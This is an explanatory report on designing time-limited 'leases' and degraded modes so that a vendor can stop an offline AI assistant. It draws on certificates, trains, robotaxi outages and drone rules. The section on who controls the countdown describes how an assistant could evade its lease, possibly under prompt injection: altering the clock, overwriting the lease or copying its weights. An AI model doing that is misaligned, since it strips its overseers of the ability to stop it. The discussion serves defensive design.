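Some ways of stopping a machine don't need a network message. A nurse can press a stop button or switch off the tablet, and a drone has to land when its fuel runs out, even if its radio has failed. But the nurse has to learn of the fault first, and the clinic's telephone may use the same satellite link as the tablet. A limited supply of power or fuel works even if nobody knows of the fault, but it is a crude limit, and a clinic with a generator can keep recharging its tablets. A lease is a software version of this limit. It gives the tablet permission to run for a limited time, and only the vendor can renew it.

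### How a lease works

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. Local copies are fast to read, but they go out of date when somebody changes the original. In an early version of the Andrew file system, computers checked with the server whenever a user opened a file, which overloaded the server. The later version had the server notify computers of changes, so a computer that had lost contact could keep using an old file. To limit this problem, computers contacted the server every ten minutes.

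Gray and Cheriton's alternative was the lease, which lets a computer use its copy of a file for a fixed time, such as 10 seconds, without checking with the server. Before installing a new version of the file, the server asks every computer with a lease to agree. If one of them is unreachable, the server waits for its lease to expire and then installs the new version. By then it can conclude, without any message from the computer, that the computer has stopped using the old copy.

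For the clinic's assistant, a lease would work like this:

1. The tablet notes the time on its own clock and sends the server a request that contains a new random number.
2. The server checks whether the vendor still allows this model on this tablet. If so, it returns a signed grant with the same random number and a duration, such as 24 hours.
3. The tablet verifies the signature and the number, then counts down 24 hours from the time it noted in step 1.
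4. While the tablet is connected, it repeats the exchange every few minutes, and each new grant replaces the old one.
5. If the countdown reaches zero, the tablet stops the model until it receives another grant.

To stop the model everywhere, the vendor stops issuing grants. It should also send an ordinary stop order, which works much faster on connected tablets.

The countdown has to start when the tablet sends the request. If it started when the grant arrived, an attacker could intercept a grant and deliver it a week later, and the tablet would run for another 24 hours. The server cannot sign a grant before the tablet asks for it, so a countdown that starts with the request always ends within 24 hours of the signature. The tablet loses the few seconds that the messages take to travel. Gray and Cheriton subtract the same kind of delay, and an allowance for differences between clocks, when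 they calculate how long a lease is useful to its holder.

A slow clock makes the lease last longer than the vendor intended. Suppose that the lease is *L* hours and the tablet's clock is slow by a fraction *r*, so it advances only 1 − *r* hours for every real hour. Counting down *L* hours then takes *L*/(1 − *r*) real hours. The server signs its last grant no later than the moment the vendor decides to stop, which gives a limit on the stop delay, the longest time the tablet can keep running after that decision:

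stop delay ≤ L / (1 − r)

With a 24-hour lease and a clock that is slow by 0.1%, the tablet stops at most 24 hours and 86 seconds after the decision. If the clock runs at half speed, the limit is 48 hours, and if the clock has stopped, there is no limit. A fast clock is safer because it only ends the lease early. Gray and Cheriton point out that the server and the tablet don't need to agree on the time of day if the grant contains a duration instead of an expiry date. The vendor only needs to know how far the tablet's clock can drift.

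Ordinary tablets also let users change the date, so the countdown should use a counter that ignores the date setting and keeps running while the tablet sleeps. If that counter resets to zero when the tablet restarts, the software cannot calculate how long the tablet was off, and the safe choice is to require a new grant. A flat battery during a storm would then end the lease early.

### Who controls the countdown

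Gray and Cheriton's guarantee holds despite lost messages and crashes, but it does not cover Byzantine failures, in which a machine may behave in any way at all. A lease works only if something on the tablet enforces it. That enforcement program should be separate from the model and able to start and stop it, and the model must not be able to alter the program.

This matters most for assistants that can run commands or edit files, because they could change the clock, overwrite the saved lease, or copy the model's weights to another folder and start them there. An attacker could direct an assistant to do this by prompt injection, so the assistant would not need a motive of its own. Running the checker under a separate account, with permissions that the assistant's tools lack, would block the simplest of these attacks. The checker should also control access to the weights, because a checker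 that only closes the app would leave them available to other programs.

Chip-enforced licences are one attempt to stop a tablet's owner from removing the checker. The nurses have little reason to want a model that gives wrong doses. But when a lease expires on the second night of a storm, they cannot tell whether the vendor has withdrawn the model or the link is down. They may be tempted to bypass the checker if a colleague knows how.

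### How long should the clinic's lease last?

Gray and Cheriton chose their 10-second lease mainly to reduce server load. They measured that it cut the traffic for checking files to 10% of what the server handled without leases, and that longer leases reduced it little further. They assumed that failures were too rare to affect average response times much. Server load is a minor concern for the clinic's vendor, because 10,000 tablets that each renew every five minutes would send only about 33 requests a second. A lease of a few seconds is impractical for the clinic because of its outages.

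Suppose the clinic has 12 outages a year, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours. Under this distribution, short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than a lease of *L* hours is e^(−L/2). An outage that has already outlasted the lease continues for another 2 hours on average, however long it has lasted so far. If the tablet renews so often that it enters each outage with almost a full lease, the expected loss is:

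hours lost a year = 12 × e^(−L/2) × 2 = 24e^(−L/2)

With a one-hour lease, the clinic would therefore be without the assistant for 14.6 hours a year. An eight-hour lease would reduce that to about 26 minutes, and a 24-hour lease to about half a second. On these figures, the vendor would have no reason to choose a lease longer than a day.

But some storms at the clinic last for days. Suppose one outage every five years lasts 72 hours. A 24-hour lease would run out after the first day and leave the clinic without the assistant for the other 48 hours, an average of 9.6 hours a year.

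| Lease | Hours lost a year to ordinary outages | Hours lost a year to the 72-hour outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the model stops as soon as contact is lost | 24 | 14.4 | 38.4 |
| 1 hour | 14.6 | 14.2 | 28.8 |
| 8 hours | 0.44 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| 24 hours | Almost none | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 72 hours | Almost none | None | Almost none |

For any lease of eight hours or more, the rare storm causes nearly all of the loss, so it should determine the choice of lease. A vendor could easily overlook it, because a single year of records has about an 80% chance of containing no such storm. If the vendor then fitted an exponential distribution to the ordinary outages, it would predict an outage of more than a day about once in 14,000 years.

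A longer lease also lets a faulty model run longer after the vendor decides to shut it down. With the outages above, a tablet is out of contact for 0.44% of the year, so about 44 of the 10,000 tablets would be unreachable at a typical moment. If each tablet gets one question a month about the affected drug for an infant, and all 44 run for the full lease, they would answer one or two such questions with a 24-hour lease and about four with a 72-hour lease. But with the 24-hour lease, the clinics would together lose about 4,000 tablet-days of assistance a year. For this fault, a 72-hour lease looks like the better choice.

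The comparison could change if a fault affects every answer, or if the vendor has to stop the model during a large storm. If the storm has cut off 1,000 tablets, they could answer about 33 of the dangerous questions within a 24-hour lease and 100 within a 72-hour lease. The vendor could also give prescriptions a shorter lease than guidance.

Leases also work on the 3% of tablets that never connect again, which no update can reach. With a 72-hour lease, these tablets stop within three days of their last renewal, but so do tablets that a clinic keeps offline on purpose. If the vendor goes out of business, as the makers of the Moxie robot did, every tablet stops when its lease expires, even though the weights are still on it. A responsible vendor could issue a final grant with no time limit before closing its servers, but it could then no longer stop the model.

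### What happened with web certificates

Web browsers have faced the same choice for decades. A website's certificate is a statement, signed by a company or charity called a certificate authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke the certificate early, but browsers have to find out that it has been revoked. For many years, they usually checked with the authority's server when they connected to a site.

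Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, examined what browsers do when they cannot check whether a website's certificate has been revoked. *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, describes a test in which every revocation check returned an error. The browsers generally failed open, meaning they loaded the site anyway. Internet Explorer and Safari gave no warning. Firefox only removed the mark it normally showed for a higher-security certificate. Chrome on Windows displayed a small warning, which Langley expected many people to ignore.

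Browser makers had good reasons to let pages load when a revocation check could not be completed. Hotel Wi-Fi often requires guests to log in on a secure page while blocking all other traffic, including revocation checks, so a browser that failed closed could not load the login page. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that failing closed would have let attackers take down a large part of the web by overloading one authority's servers.

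Langley argued that failing open made the checks useless against the attackers they were meant to stop. An attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to exploit a stolen key, and can usually block the revocation check as well. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Similarly, anyone who wants to keep using an AI model that its maker has withdrawn can avoid the check by disconnecting from the network.

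Langley's criticism applies less to accidents. Langley made an exception for checks on downloaded programs, because a criminal who emails someone a malicious program usually cannot also block that person's connection. The dosing error is similar because nobody at the clinic is trying to evade the vendor's order. The tablets are in contact more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary stop order would reach most of them quickly even if they fail open.

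Browser makers found two better approaches. One was to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. Chrome began doing this in 2012, and Langley noted that an attacker would have to block the list continuously from the moment of revocation, which is harder than blocking one check. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that Chrome's list covers only about 1% of revocations, and describes a more compact list for Firefox that covers all of them. Firefox updates its list every 12 hours and downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day. An AI vendor could send tablets a much smaller list of withdrawn models. But a tablet that never receives the latest list would keep running, so this method does not limit the stop delay.

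The other approach was to make certificates expire sooner. In 2011, Langley had proposed certificates that last only a few days, which are effectively leases. An authority that wanted to revoke one could "just stop renewing it", and a six-hour failure at the authority would not disrupt anyone.

The industry has since moved in that direction. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, closed its live checking service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. Let's Encrypt closed it mainly to protect privacy, because each check revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. A medical assistant that requested its vendor's permission before every answer would create a similar record of when nurses use it, while renewing a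 lease on a fixed schedule would reveal much less.

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for certificates, voted to cut their maximum life from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 certificate issuers voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and that five issuers abstained. The ballot describes revocation services as unreliable but expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". The limit falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

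Much shorter certificates are available but optional. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that any Let's Encrypt customer can choose certificates that last 160 hours. A thief could use a stolen key for at most 160 hours, rather than up to 90 days with a standard certificate. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make the short certificates its default, because many customers have not fully automated their renewals. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (Let's Encrypt, updated July 2026) states that the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but that Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

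A failure in May 2026 gave some idea of how this arrangement copes when the issuer has a problem. Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates after it found that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field, according to its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). The halt lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, according to Taylor's *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next* (2026). Let's Encrypt did not revoke the certificates that websites were already using. The halt took up only about 1.5% of the life of even a 160-hour certificate, so a site that renewed a day early would have had plenty of time to try again. If certificates had lasted one hour, every site that depended on Let's Encrypt would have needed a renewal during the halt.

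Certificates are therefore good evidence that millions of separate systems can renew time-limited permissions automatically, and that those permissions can remain valid through a failure at the issuer. They are weaker evidence that a device will stop itself. When a website's certificate expires, the visitor's browser rejects it, and the website cannot prevent that. On the clinic's tablet, however, the checker runs on the same machine as the model it has to stop.

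### How trains handle a lost connection

European trains are closer to the clinic's situation because the equipment that enforces their limits is on board. Under the European Train Control System, a train may travel only as far as its movement authority allows. At Level 2 of the system, a radio block centre sends this authority by radio and extends it as the track ahead becomes free. If the train passes the end of its authority without permission, the onboard equipment brakes it to a halt (a "train trip").

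A train's movement authority limits distance, so it still works if the radio fails. A train that receives no further messages may continue only to the end of the track it already has permission to use. The control centre can also attach a timer that shortens the authority when the time runs out. An AI vendor could similarly allow a fixed number of uses between renewals, such as 50 suggested doses. A slow clock would not affect that limit, although the checker would need to store the count where nobody could reset it. The limit would not work as a deadline, because a clinic with few patients might take weeks to use its 50 doses.

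The control centre can send a train an emergency stop, but the train may be out of contact at the time. The system therefore also limits the time since the last message. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry in the EU railway agency's technical register, defines this limit as the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. If a country set the limit at 20 seconds, a train travelling at 200 kilometres an hour would cover about 1.1 kilometres before it reacted.

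Each country also chooses how a train reacts to lost contact. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, lists three options: a train trip, an application of the ordinary service brake, or no reaction. Even with no reaction, the train must stop at the end of its existing authority. A train that applies the service brake can release it if a new message arrives before the train has stopped. If the train stops without a new authority, the system shortens the old one to the train's current position. The driver then has to contact the signaller, who can authorise the train to continue.

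The time limit does not apply in a "radio hole", a stretch of track known to have no signal. The clinic's vendor could make a similar allowance for storms. Gray and Cheriton's design lets the server set a different lease length for each computer, so the vendor could give the clinic 96 hours instead of 24 when a storm is forecast. The server would have to grant the longer lease before the link failed. If the tablet could extend its own lease by reporting a storm, someone could falsely report one to keep using a withdrawn model.

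Railways have also had to consider the harm that stopping can do. Europe's Rail's *T64 Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) examines what happens when a signaller has to protect a whole area in an emergency. Tripping every train there would take control away from the drivers, wear the brakes heavily and possibly damage heavy freight trains, even though only a few of the trains might meet the danger. Getting them all moving again would also take longer. Lowering the trains' permitted speed instead would leave the drivers in control and help them avoid stopping in unsuitable places. The clinic's vendor has a similar reason not to cut off everything at once, since a lease could expire while a nurse is treating a child.

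## What should a system do when it loses its server?

When an AI system loses its server, it can fail open by continuing to run or fail closed by stopping, and neither is right for every function. Electric locks present a similar choice. In a power cut, a clinic's medicine store should stay locked, but its fire exit should open. Stopping is the cautious option for a feature that draws pictures, but a car that stops in traffic can cause harm.

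### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its driving software on board each car. When the software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these staff advise the car but do not take control of it. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes, though, the software first requests confirmation that it is safe to go, and the car waits for a reply.

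On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described how its robotaxis fared in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending staff far more confirmation requests than usual. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars sat waiting at intersections where the lights were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of it the next day.

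The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the 829 cars that entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.)

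The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), focuses on the consequences. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The agency acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the problems caused by the cars from those caused by the blackout in its records.

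Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Waymo's explanation is similar in some respects. The company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked well in smaller outages. At a March 2026 city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations. The power company's forecasts of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Waymo apologised for its poor communication with the city,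 but it told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules should address.

Koopman is probably right about that evening, since an earlier suspension would have kept many cars off the streets. But the software also contributed, because it made cars wait for a person at intersections that they could usually cross unaided. Waymo has since worked on both problems. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals surge. California has also acted. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports a 30-second limit for answering first responders, and Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, describes penalties for obstructions of more than 30 minutes.

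Most of the waiting cars were probably still connected. Their requests arrived, but nobody was free to answer. An overloaded server and a broken link have much the same effect on a car that needs an answer before it moves. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if the power cut had also disabled all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help.

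### How the queue builds up

Remote help can run out quickly, even when a company has more staff than it usually needs. Suppose a company has 40 people on duty to help 1,000 cars. Each car makes two requests per hour of driving, and each request takes a staff member 30 seconds. That is 2,000 requests an hour, or 60,000 seconds of work. One person can do 3,600 seconds of work in an hour, so the company needs about 17 people, fewer than half of those on duty.

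Then the lights go out and requests rise tenfold, to 20,000 an hour. The 40 staff can answer 120 each, or 4,800 in total, so the backlog initially grows at this rate:

20,000 − 4,800 = 15,200 requests an hour

The backlog grows by about 250 requests a minute at first, but growth soon slows because there are only 1,000 cars and a waiting car makes no new requests. The backlog stops growing when requests fall to the 4,800 an hour that the staff can handle. Each moving car makes 20 requests an hour, so this happens when 240 cars are moving and the other 760 are waiting. A typical car then drives for three minutes and waits nine and a half minutes for help.

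If every light failed at once, about 620 cars would be waiting after five minutes and more than 730 after ten. A real blackout spreads unevenly and cars reach dark signals at different times, so managers would probably have longer to react, but it would still be a mistake to wait until the queue became serious.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much each remedy helps:

| Change | Cars waiting or receiving help |
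|---|---|
| None | 760 of 1,000 |
| Twice as many staff | 520 of 1,000 |
| Half the fleet withdrawn before the surge | 260 of 500 |
| Cars settle four in five of the requests themselves | About 32 of 1,000 |
| Half the fleet withdrawn, and cars settle four in five | About 16 of 500 |

Giving the cars more authority over common cases helps most, because it removes the need for a request, but it also gives up the most supervision. A car that crosses a dark junction without confirmation may occasionally misjudge it, so the company needs good evidence that the software handles such junctions well. Waymo had some evidence from 7,000 crossings, though staff had given confirmation before some of them.

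Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to the March hearing, and more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout. SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. Shanghai's far stricter rules allow at most three test or demonstration cars per remote safety officer, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), so a fleet of 1,000 would need at least 334 officers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies should at least have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

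Prioritizing requests changes who waits, but doesn't shorten the queue. With 40 staff working, one finishes a request every 0.75 seconds on average. A car blocking an ambulance would get attention in about a second if moved to the front, instead of waiting nine minutes in an ordinary queue. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies manage such queues badly, and that poor sorting can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may tell one to move when it has nowhere to go.

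Withdrawing the fleet works only if the company does it before the cars need help to reach the depot, because they have to cross the same dark intersections on the way. Withdrawal also takes away a way to travel from passengers who may have few alternatives. During the blackout, one San Francisco resident had to book an Uber to the airport because his train station had closed. A sensible order is to refuse new trips first, then let passengers finish their journeys, and then park the empty cars out of the way.

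Waymo followed something like this plan on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet, and paused the service at around 11 am. At least two cars still got stuck, one of them at a flooded intersection. That is far fewer than in December, but the two events are too different to compare closely.

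A system can wait for instructions only as long as its power lasts. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymo cars idled in San Francisco's holiday gridlock in July 2026 until their batteries ran out, and then blocked traffic for hours. A car that stops to wait for instructions should therefore park somewhere harmless while it still has enough charge.

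### A stop on the ring roads of Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Standard) cites local media reports that some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars. Other vehicles ran into several of the taxis, but nobody was hurt.

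Two explanations have circulated. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes this second account to a preliminary investigation, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters. Baidu restarted a limited service in outlying districts in August but had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

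The two explanations call for different fixes. If the cars lost contact, they needed a better rule for that situation, such as leaving the ring road at the next exit before parking. If engineers sent the order, the remote control worked as Baidu built it, and the command caused harm because it didn't account for each car's location. A stop command could include the same rule, so that cars would finish the manoeuvre and park unless it was dangerous to keep moving. An immediate halt would then need a separate command, and perhaps a second person's approval.

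Smith has argued for years that engineering standards should set minimum requirements for a safe stop, because a car that pauses in a live lane has not stopped safely. Similarly, a draft Chinese national standard finished in June 2026 requires a car to control itself reasonably with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

### Lost-link rules for drones and weapons

Aircraft cannot stop in a lane as cars can, so drone makers have had to plan for lost contact from the start. Pilots call it "lost link" when a drone stops receiving their commands. Many consumer drones let the owner choose before take-off whether the drone will then hover, land or return to its starting point. A drone that hovers will eventually run out of power, one that lands may come down in a lake, and one that returns may hit a building if its owner set the return height too low. The owner knows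 the surroundings, so they can pick the least bad option.

When larger unmanned aircraft lose their control link, they typically follow a route that the crew programmed before the flight. In US airspace, they can also transmit the code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that the link is lost. The controllers can't command the aircraft, but if they know its programmed route, they can keep other aircraft out of its way. A firefighter who encounters a stalled robotaxi with its hazard lights on has much less information to plan with.

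A weapon that keeps operating without contact could kill the wrong people. The US Department of Defense addressed this risk in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a human operator has selected. Under the 2012 text, if such a weapon is on an unmanned platform and communications degrade or fail, it must not select and attack new targets by itself, but it may complete an attack on a target the operator had already chosen. The 2023 text also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Otherwise they must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so the time limit works partly like a lease.

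The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but most need approval from senior officials. The exceptions include some supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases or ships. Stopping can be deadly here too, because a missile defence that stopped whenever its link failed could let a missile through.

Critics of strict lost-link rules argue that if every drone gives up when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat the whole fleet by jamming its radio links, so the side that drops the rule gains an advantage. The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. Heavy jamming there has led both armies to use drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and drones with software that follows a target for the last part of the flight. The cable keeps a human in control, and the tracking software can comply with the 2012 rule if an operator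 picks the target before the link fails. Jamming therefore creates pressure for more autonomy, but it does not by itself force an army to let a drone choose whom to attack. The pressure is likely to grow if jammers reach further, because operators would then have to choose targets earlier and with poorer information.

The clinic has no such enemy, and storms don't get worse when the assistant can work through them. The vendor can therefore choose the rules by comparing how much each option would harm patients.

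### Degraded modes for the clinic

A degraded mode is the reduced set of functions that a system keeps when it can't reach its server. The clinic's assistant needs a separate rule for each of its three functions.

| Function | Without contact | Harm if it stops | Harm if it runs unsupervised | Check that moves onto the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up of guidance | Runs for 30 days | Nurses rely on memory or old printouts | A nurse may follow an outdated page | Signature, version and date of each page |
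| Suggested doses | Run for 72 hours, with a clinician's approval | More slips in manual calculation | A withdrawn model may keep giving wrong doses | Fixed table of dose limits |
| New prescriptions | Stop at once | A patient may wait for a medicine | A patient may get two drugs that interact | None that can replace the regional records |

#### Guidance

Guidance can run longest without the server because it changes slowly. Suppose the assistant stores 1,200 pages, and the vendor makes an important change to ten of them each month. After 30 days without contact, fewer than 1% of the pages would be out of date. A clinic that looks up ten pages a day would read about one outdated page in that month. If the assistant shut down instead, nurses would have to manage 300 look-ups some other way.

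The tablet should show the date of the last update on every page. At the 30-day limit, the vendor could switch off the model that searches and summarises the pages but leave the pages themselves readable. A clinic cut off for a month, perhaps after an earthquake, is better off with old guidance under a prominent warning than with none.

#### Suggested doses

For doses, the question is whether nurses would make more mistakes with an unsupervised assistant or with none. Suppose they make a serious dosing error in 2% of cases without the assistant and 0.5% with it, and that a bad fault would raise the second figure to 20%. If *q* is the chance that the vendor has discovered such a fault since the tablet lost contact, the assistant is still worth using as long as:

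0.5 + 19.5*q* < 2

This is true if *q* is below about 7.7%. If the vendor discovers a fault this bad once every two years, the chance of a discovery in any 72-hour period is only about 0.4%. Undiscovered faults don't affect the comparison, because they would be just as dangerous with a connection.

On these numbers, the clinic could safely use the assistant for about eight weeks without contact, so the 72-hour limit is not needed to protect patients during a storm. The limit makes sense because it causes the clinic almost no disruption and stops the assistant on tablets that are lost, stolen or deliberately kept offline. As the lease calculation showed, 72 hours covers the longest storm the vendor expects. A vendor whose clinics regularly lose contact for a week should choose a longer limit.

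While the tablet is offline, two checks replace the vendor's supervision. Ordinary software on the tablet compares each suggestion with a fixed table of minimum and maximum doses. If the table allows at most 30 milligrams of an antibiotic per kilogram, a 14-kilogram child can have no more than 420 milligrams, and the tablet blocks a suggestion of 4,200. The table would miss a wrong dose that falls within its limits. It could also contain an error, but it is short enough for a pharmacist to check line by line, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

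The second check is approval by a nurse or the visiting doctor. This adds little if people press the "approve" button out of habit, and Pandey and colleagues found that people can tell almost nothing about whether an answer is right from how it looks. So the screen should show the child's weight, the dose per kilogram, the arithmetic and the relevant page of the guideline, so that the nurse can redo the calculation. For the riskiest drugs, the tablet could require the nurse to enter a dose before it shows its own.

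The tablet should warn the nurses well before the 72 hours run out and let them finish a calculation they have already begun. When suggestions stop, the guidance still works, so a nurse can look up the dose per kilogram and calculate by hand. If the clinic has a radio or another telephone network, the vendor could read out a signed code that renews the permission. The code leaves the decision with the vendor, unlike an override on the tablet.

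#### Prescriptions

A new prescription needs live contact with the server because the tablet alone can't show what another clinic gave the patient yesterday. The tablet could keep a copy of the regional records for the clinic's regular patients and warn about drug combinations found there. But the copy would lack the latest prescriptions from other clinics, which matter most for this check, and anyone who stole the tablet might get the records.

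Stopping would be cruel if it left patients without medicine. Instead, the assistant prepares a draft marked as unchecked, and the clinic falls back on the procedure it would use without AI. The doctor or an authorised nurse asks the patient about other medicines, decides whether the treatment can wait, and if it can't, writes a prescription on paper. A person then takes responsibility for the missing check. This works only if the dispensary accepts paper prescriptions and somebody has kept the forms.

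#### When the server is slow

The San Francisco queue suggests that a system should also treat a very slow server as a lost one. A regional server can be reachable but so busy that answers take ten minutes, and a nurse who watches a progress bar for that long may be worse off than one who knows the link is down. The tablet should stop waiting after a fixed time, perhaps 20 seconds, and enter its degraded mode. It should return to normal only after the connection has been stable for several minutes. Otherwise a weak link could switch prescriptions on and off repeatedly, and the nurses would stop paying attention to the messages.

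The screen should always state which functions are available, which model is answering and when the tablet last had contact.

### Reconnecting after a storm

The return of the link brings risks of its own. The tablet may have a stop order waiting for it, and the server may have prescriptions waiting on the tablet. A safe order is:

1. The tablet checks for stop orders and renews its permission to run. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the tablet stops it before doing anything else.
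2. It downloads urgent small files, such as a block on one drug or a new table of dose limits.
3. It sends the latest fingerprint of its log, and then the log itself if the clinic has agreed to share it.
4. It shows the nurses each draft prescription, and sends a draft for checking only after a nurse confirms it.
5. It downloads large files, such as new weights, when nobody needs the link.

The fourth step matters because a draft can become dangerous while it waits. The patient may have recovered, gone to hospital, or received the same drug on a paper prescription. If the tablet sent every draft automatically, the dispensary could issue a second supply. Staff should enter the paper prescriptions first, so that the regional server checks the drafts against a complete record. Each draft also needs a unique number. If the link drops before the server's reply arrives, the tablet can resend the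 draft, and the server will use the number to avoid issuing the medicine twice.

The vendor should review any logs it receives. If the logs show that nurses approved every suggestion within two seconds, their approval was a weak check on the system's suggestions.

Many tablets may reconnect at once. Suppose the vendor's own server fails for an hour, and all 10,000 tablets contact it in the second it returns. If it can handle 100 requests a second, the last tablet waits 100 seconds. If each tablet instead gives up after five seconds and tries again, the server processes requests that the tablets have already abandoned while new ones keep arriving, and it may fail again. This resembles the confirmation requests in San Francisco, where one cause led many machines to request help at the same time.

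The usual remedy is for each tablet to wait a random time before trying again, and to double the maximum wait after every failure. If the 10,000 tablets spread their first attempts over ten minutes, the server receives about 17 requests a second, which it can handle easily. Without the randomness, the tablets would all wait the same time and return together. Stop orders and renewals should also go ahead of logs, so that a large upload cannot delay a more important message.

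### Drills with the server switched off

A degraded mode that nobody has used is likely to fail in some ordinary way. The nurses may not know where the paper forms are, or an update may have made the dosing software depend on a remote login. The vendor can find such faults by switching off the server. Testing should start with spare tablets and invented patients, then move to a quiet afternoon at a real clinic, with a way to restore the link immediately.

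An afternoon is too short to test a 72-hour limit. The vendor can leave a spare tablet disconnected for four days, or use a test version in which three minutes count as three days. The vendor should also test a slow server, because only cutting the link would not have revealed Waymo's problem. It should test many tablets together too, because Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages, which gave little indication of what would happen when hundreds of cars needed answers in the same hour.

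On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. SFMTA has since asked state regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and take part in joint exercises, on paper and, where a city requests them, on the road. It wants the requirements to grow with the size of the fleet. The clinic's vendor could likewise repeat its drills each time the number of tablets doubles, since a server and support desk that coped with 1,000 clinics may not cope with 2,000.

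## Can chips and encryption enforce a remote decision offline?

A software lease works only if the owner leaves its checking program alone. Someone with full control of the clinic's tablet could copy the weights to a laptop and run them with free software, or restore a full backup of the tablet made before the lease ran out.

The clinic has little reason to do this, but it might appeal to a thief, a customer who has stopped paying, or a group that wants a powerful model its maker has withdrawn for safety reasons. To enforce its decisions on them, the vendor has to make the weights unreadable outside approved software, rely on chips that run only with permission, or keep part of the model off the device.

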